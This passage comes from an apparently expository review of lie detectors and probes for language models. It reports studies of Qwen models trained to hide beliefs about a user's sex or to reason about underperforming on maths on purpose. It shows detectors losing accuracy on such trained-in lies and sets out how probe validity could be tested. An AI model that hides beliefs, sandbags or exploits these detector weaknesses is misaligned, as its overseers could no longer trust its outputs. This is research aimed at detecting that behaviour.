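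To make each model, they wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected the base model's reasoning and replies under that prompt, and trained the model on them without the prompt. They discarded examples in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But a model can also learn to write such reasoning automatically, so they gave some of the models new tasks that need the belief without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's sex. The models with a belief about the user's sex acted on it in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

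They then tested four detectors. One was another language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning. Two were familiar probes, one trained on honest and deceptive instructions and the other the "Did you lie?" probe. The fourth classified the pattern of the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that followed each reply. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5.

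| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. But the researchers had selected the training examples because the belief was visible in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. They point out that proving a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that somebody can detect.

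Part of the fall comes from the threshold. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained-in lies, so they ranked lies above honest replies about equally well. If the scores for lies and honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold at that AUROC gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The probe trained on instructions got only 0.52 because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold did not suit these replies. The drop in its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75 is a better measure of how much worse it became at separating lies from honest replies.

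The cause of the fall also differs between detectors. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make the model keep the user's sex secret, the probe trained on instructions and the detector that uses unrelated questions still did badly, so both seem to generalise poorly to this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that training had weakened its signal. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. All 13 models come from two closely related versions of Qwen, so the size of the fall may differ in other models.

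### From one kind of lie to another

A detector that has learned to recognise lying in general should recognise types of lie that were missing from its training data. In an Anthropic study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this by further training Gemma 3 models, rather than using probes, to answer whether a reply was a lie. The training data contained lies that models had told under pressure, such as denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake or giving a false account of their reasoning.

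The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on types left out, which was barely better than asking the model without training it. Adding more types to the training data didn't help. Training on models that denied being able to work with pictures made of text characters did transfer to models that played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, each type of lie is a method, and the detectors had mostly learned the particular methods in their training data.

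Some of this may be due to the labels. The researchers counted a reply as a possible lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining "lies" may be reflexes, or cases where a role had changed what the model believed, and that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. If so, the detector had no single property to learn.

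Large models did much better without any training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the transcripts. But its task was close to GPT-5's, and two language models that read the same transcript may agree because both associate the same features of the text with lying. That would be agreement between similar methods, which is weak evidence of validity.

### What evidence would be enough?

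These results suggest that before claiming a probe measures truth or belief, researchers should provide labels designed to separate the target from other properties the probe might track, transfer tests with predicted scores, a probe with frozen weights, control tasks, and interventions with predicted side effects.

The labels come first because no later step can make up for bad ones. To separate truth from likelihood, compliance and the persona's belief, a researcher needs statements with every combination of the four, which makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds. Each additional rival explanation doubles the number. Regression is a poor substitute because it can remove real information along with the confound. The model's own belief is harder to separate from truth, because the two differ only where the model is wrong, and there the researcher needs evidence of what it believes. The French translations are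 a good example of such evidence, because they depend on the model's belief even though the model isn't asked about it.

A transfer test is most informative if the researcher writes down what each rival explanation predicts before running the test. The researcher also has to use the same probe in every condition, without retraining it. A probe retrained for each condition can track truth in one and compliance in another, yet score well in all of them. In Jayabahu's game, retraining a probe with differently worded prompts was enough to reverse it.

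The Neurologic Pain Signature shows how much researchers can learn from testing a frozen brain decoder. In *Representation, Pattern Information, and Brain Signatures*, Kragel, Koban and colleagues (2018) point out that retesting a decoder built for one person requires bringing that person back. The Neurologic Pain Signature uses the same weights for everybody, and many laboratories have tested it. It responds to painful heat, pressure and electric shocks, but not to harmless warmth, threats of pain, reminders of social rejection, the sight of someone else in pain or placebo treatment. Kragel and colleagues infer that it tracks some but not all of the processes behind people's reports of pain, a more precise claim than its accuracy alone could support.

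Freezing is harder with language models, because a probe's weights are meaningless in a model with different activations. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each of their 13 models. Running the base model's probe on each of them would be a useful addition. If the frozen probe failed and a new one worked, the model would still contain the information but represent it differently.

Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label, which wouldn't work if the labels of individual examples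 were shuffled. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference (its selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network's accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model because the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Activations that identify each word make the random labels easier to learn, so selectivity depends on the language model as well as the probe.

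High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the model encodes the target property, but a probe that read only the length of statements would also have high selectivity and pass a shuffled-label test.

A better control lets the control probe use the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they were detecting more than position.

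The same method would work for truth. A researcher could shuffle the truth labels among the obedient replies, and separately among the disobedient ones, so that a control probe can learn only to predict truth from obedience. If the obedient replies are all true and the disobedient ones all false, shuffling within each group changes nothing. The real probe and the control then get identical labels, so the selectivity is correctly zero.

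None of this shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Testing that requires an intervention. If pushing the model's representation along the probe's direction changes its answer from "false" to "true", that is weak evidence that the direction carries the model's belief, because a direction that only made the model say "true" more often would have the same effect. One way to distinguish the two is to push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false in two runs, one where the model is told to be honest and one where it is told to lie. If the direction carries the model's belief, the model should deny the statement when told to be honest and affirm it when told to lie. If the direction carries only a tendency to answer "false", the model should deny the statement in both runs.

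The intervention has to come before the layers where the model turns its belief into an answer, or even a real belief direction will fail the test. The researcher should also predict what the intervention won't change. Moving activations along a belief direction shouldn't make the model ignore a formatting rule, drop its persona or write less fluently. If it does, the direction probably also encodes compliance, role or likelihood.
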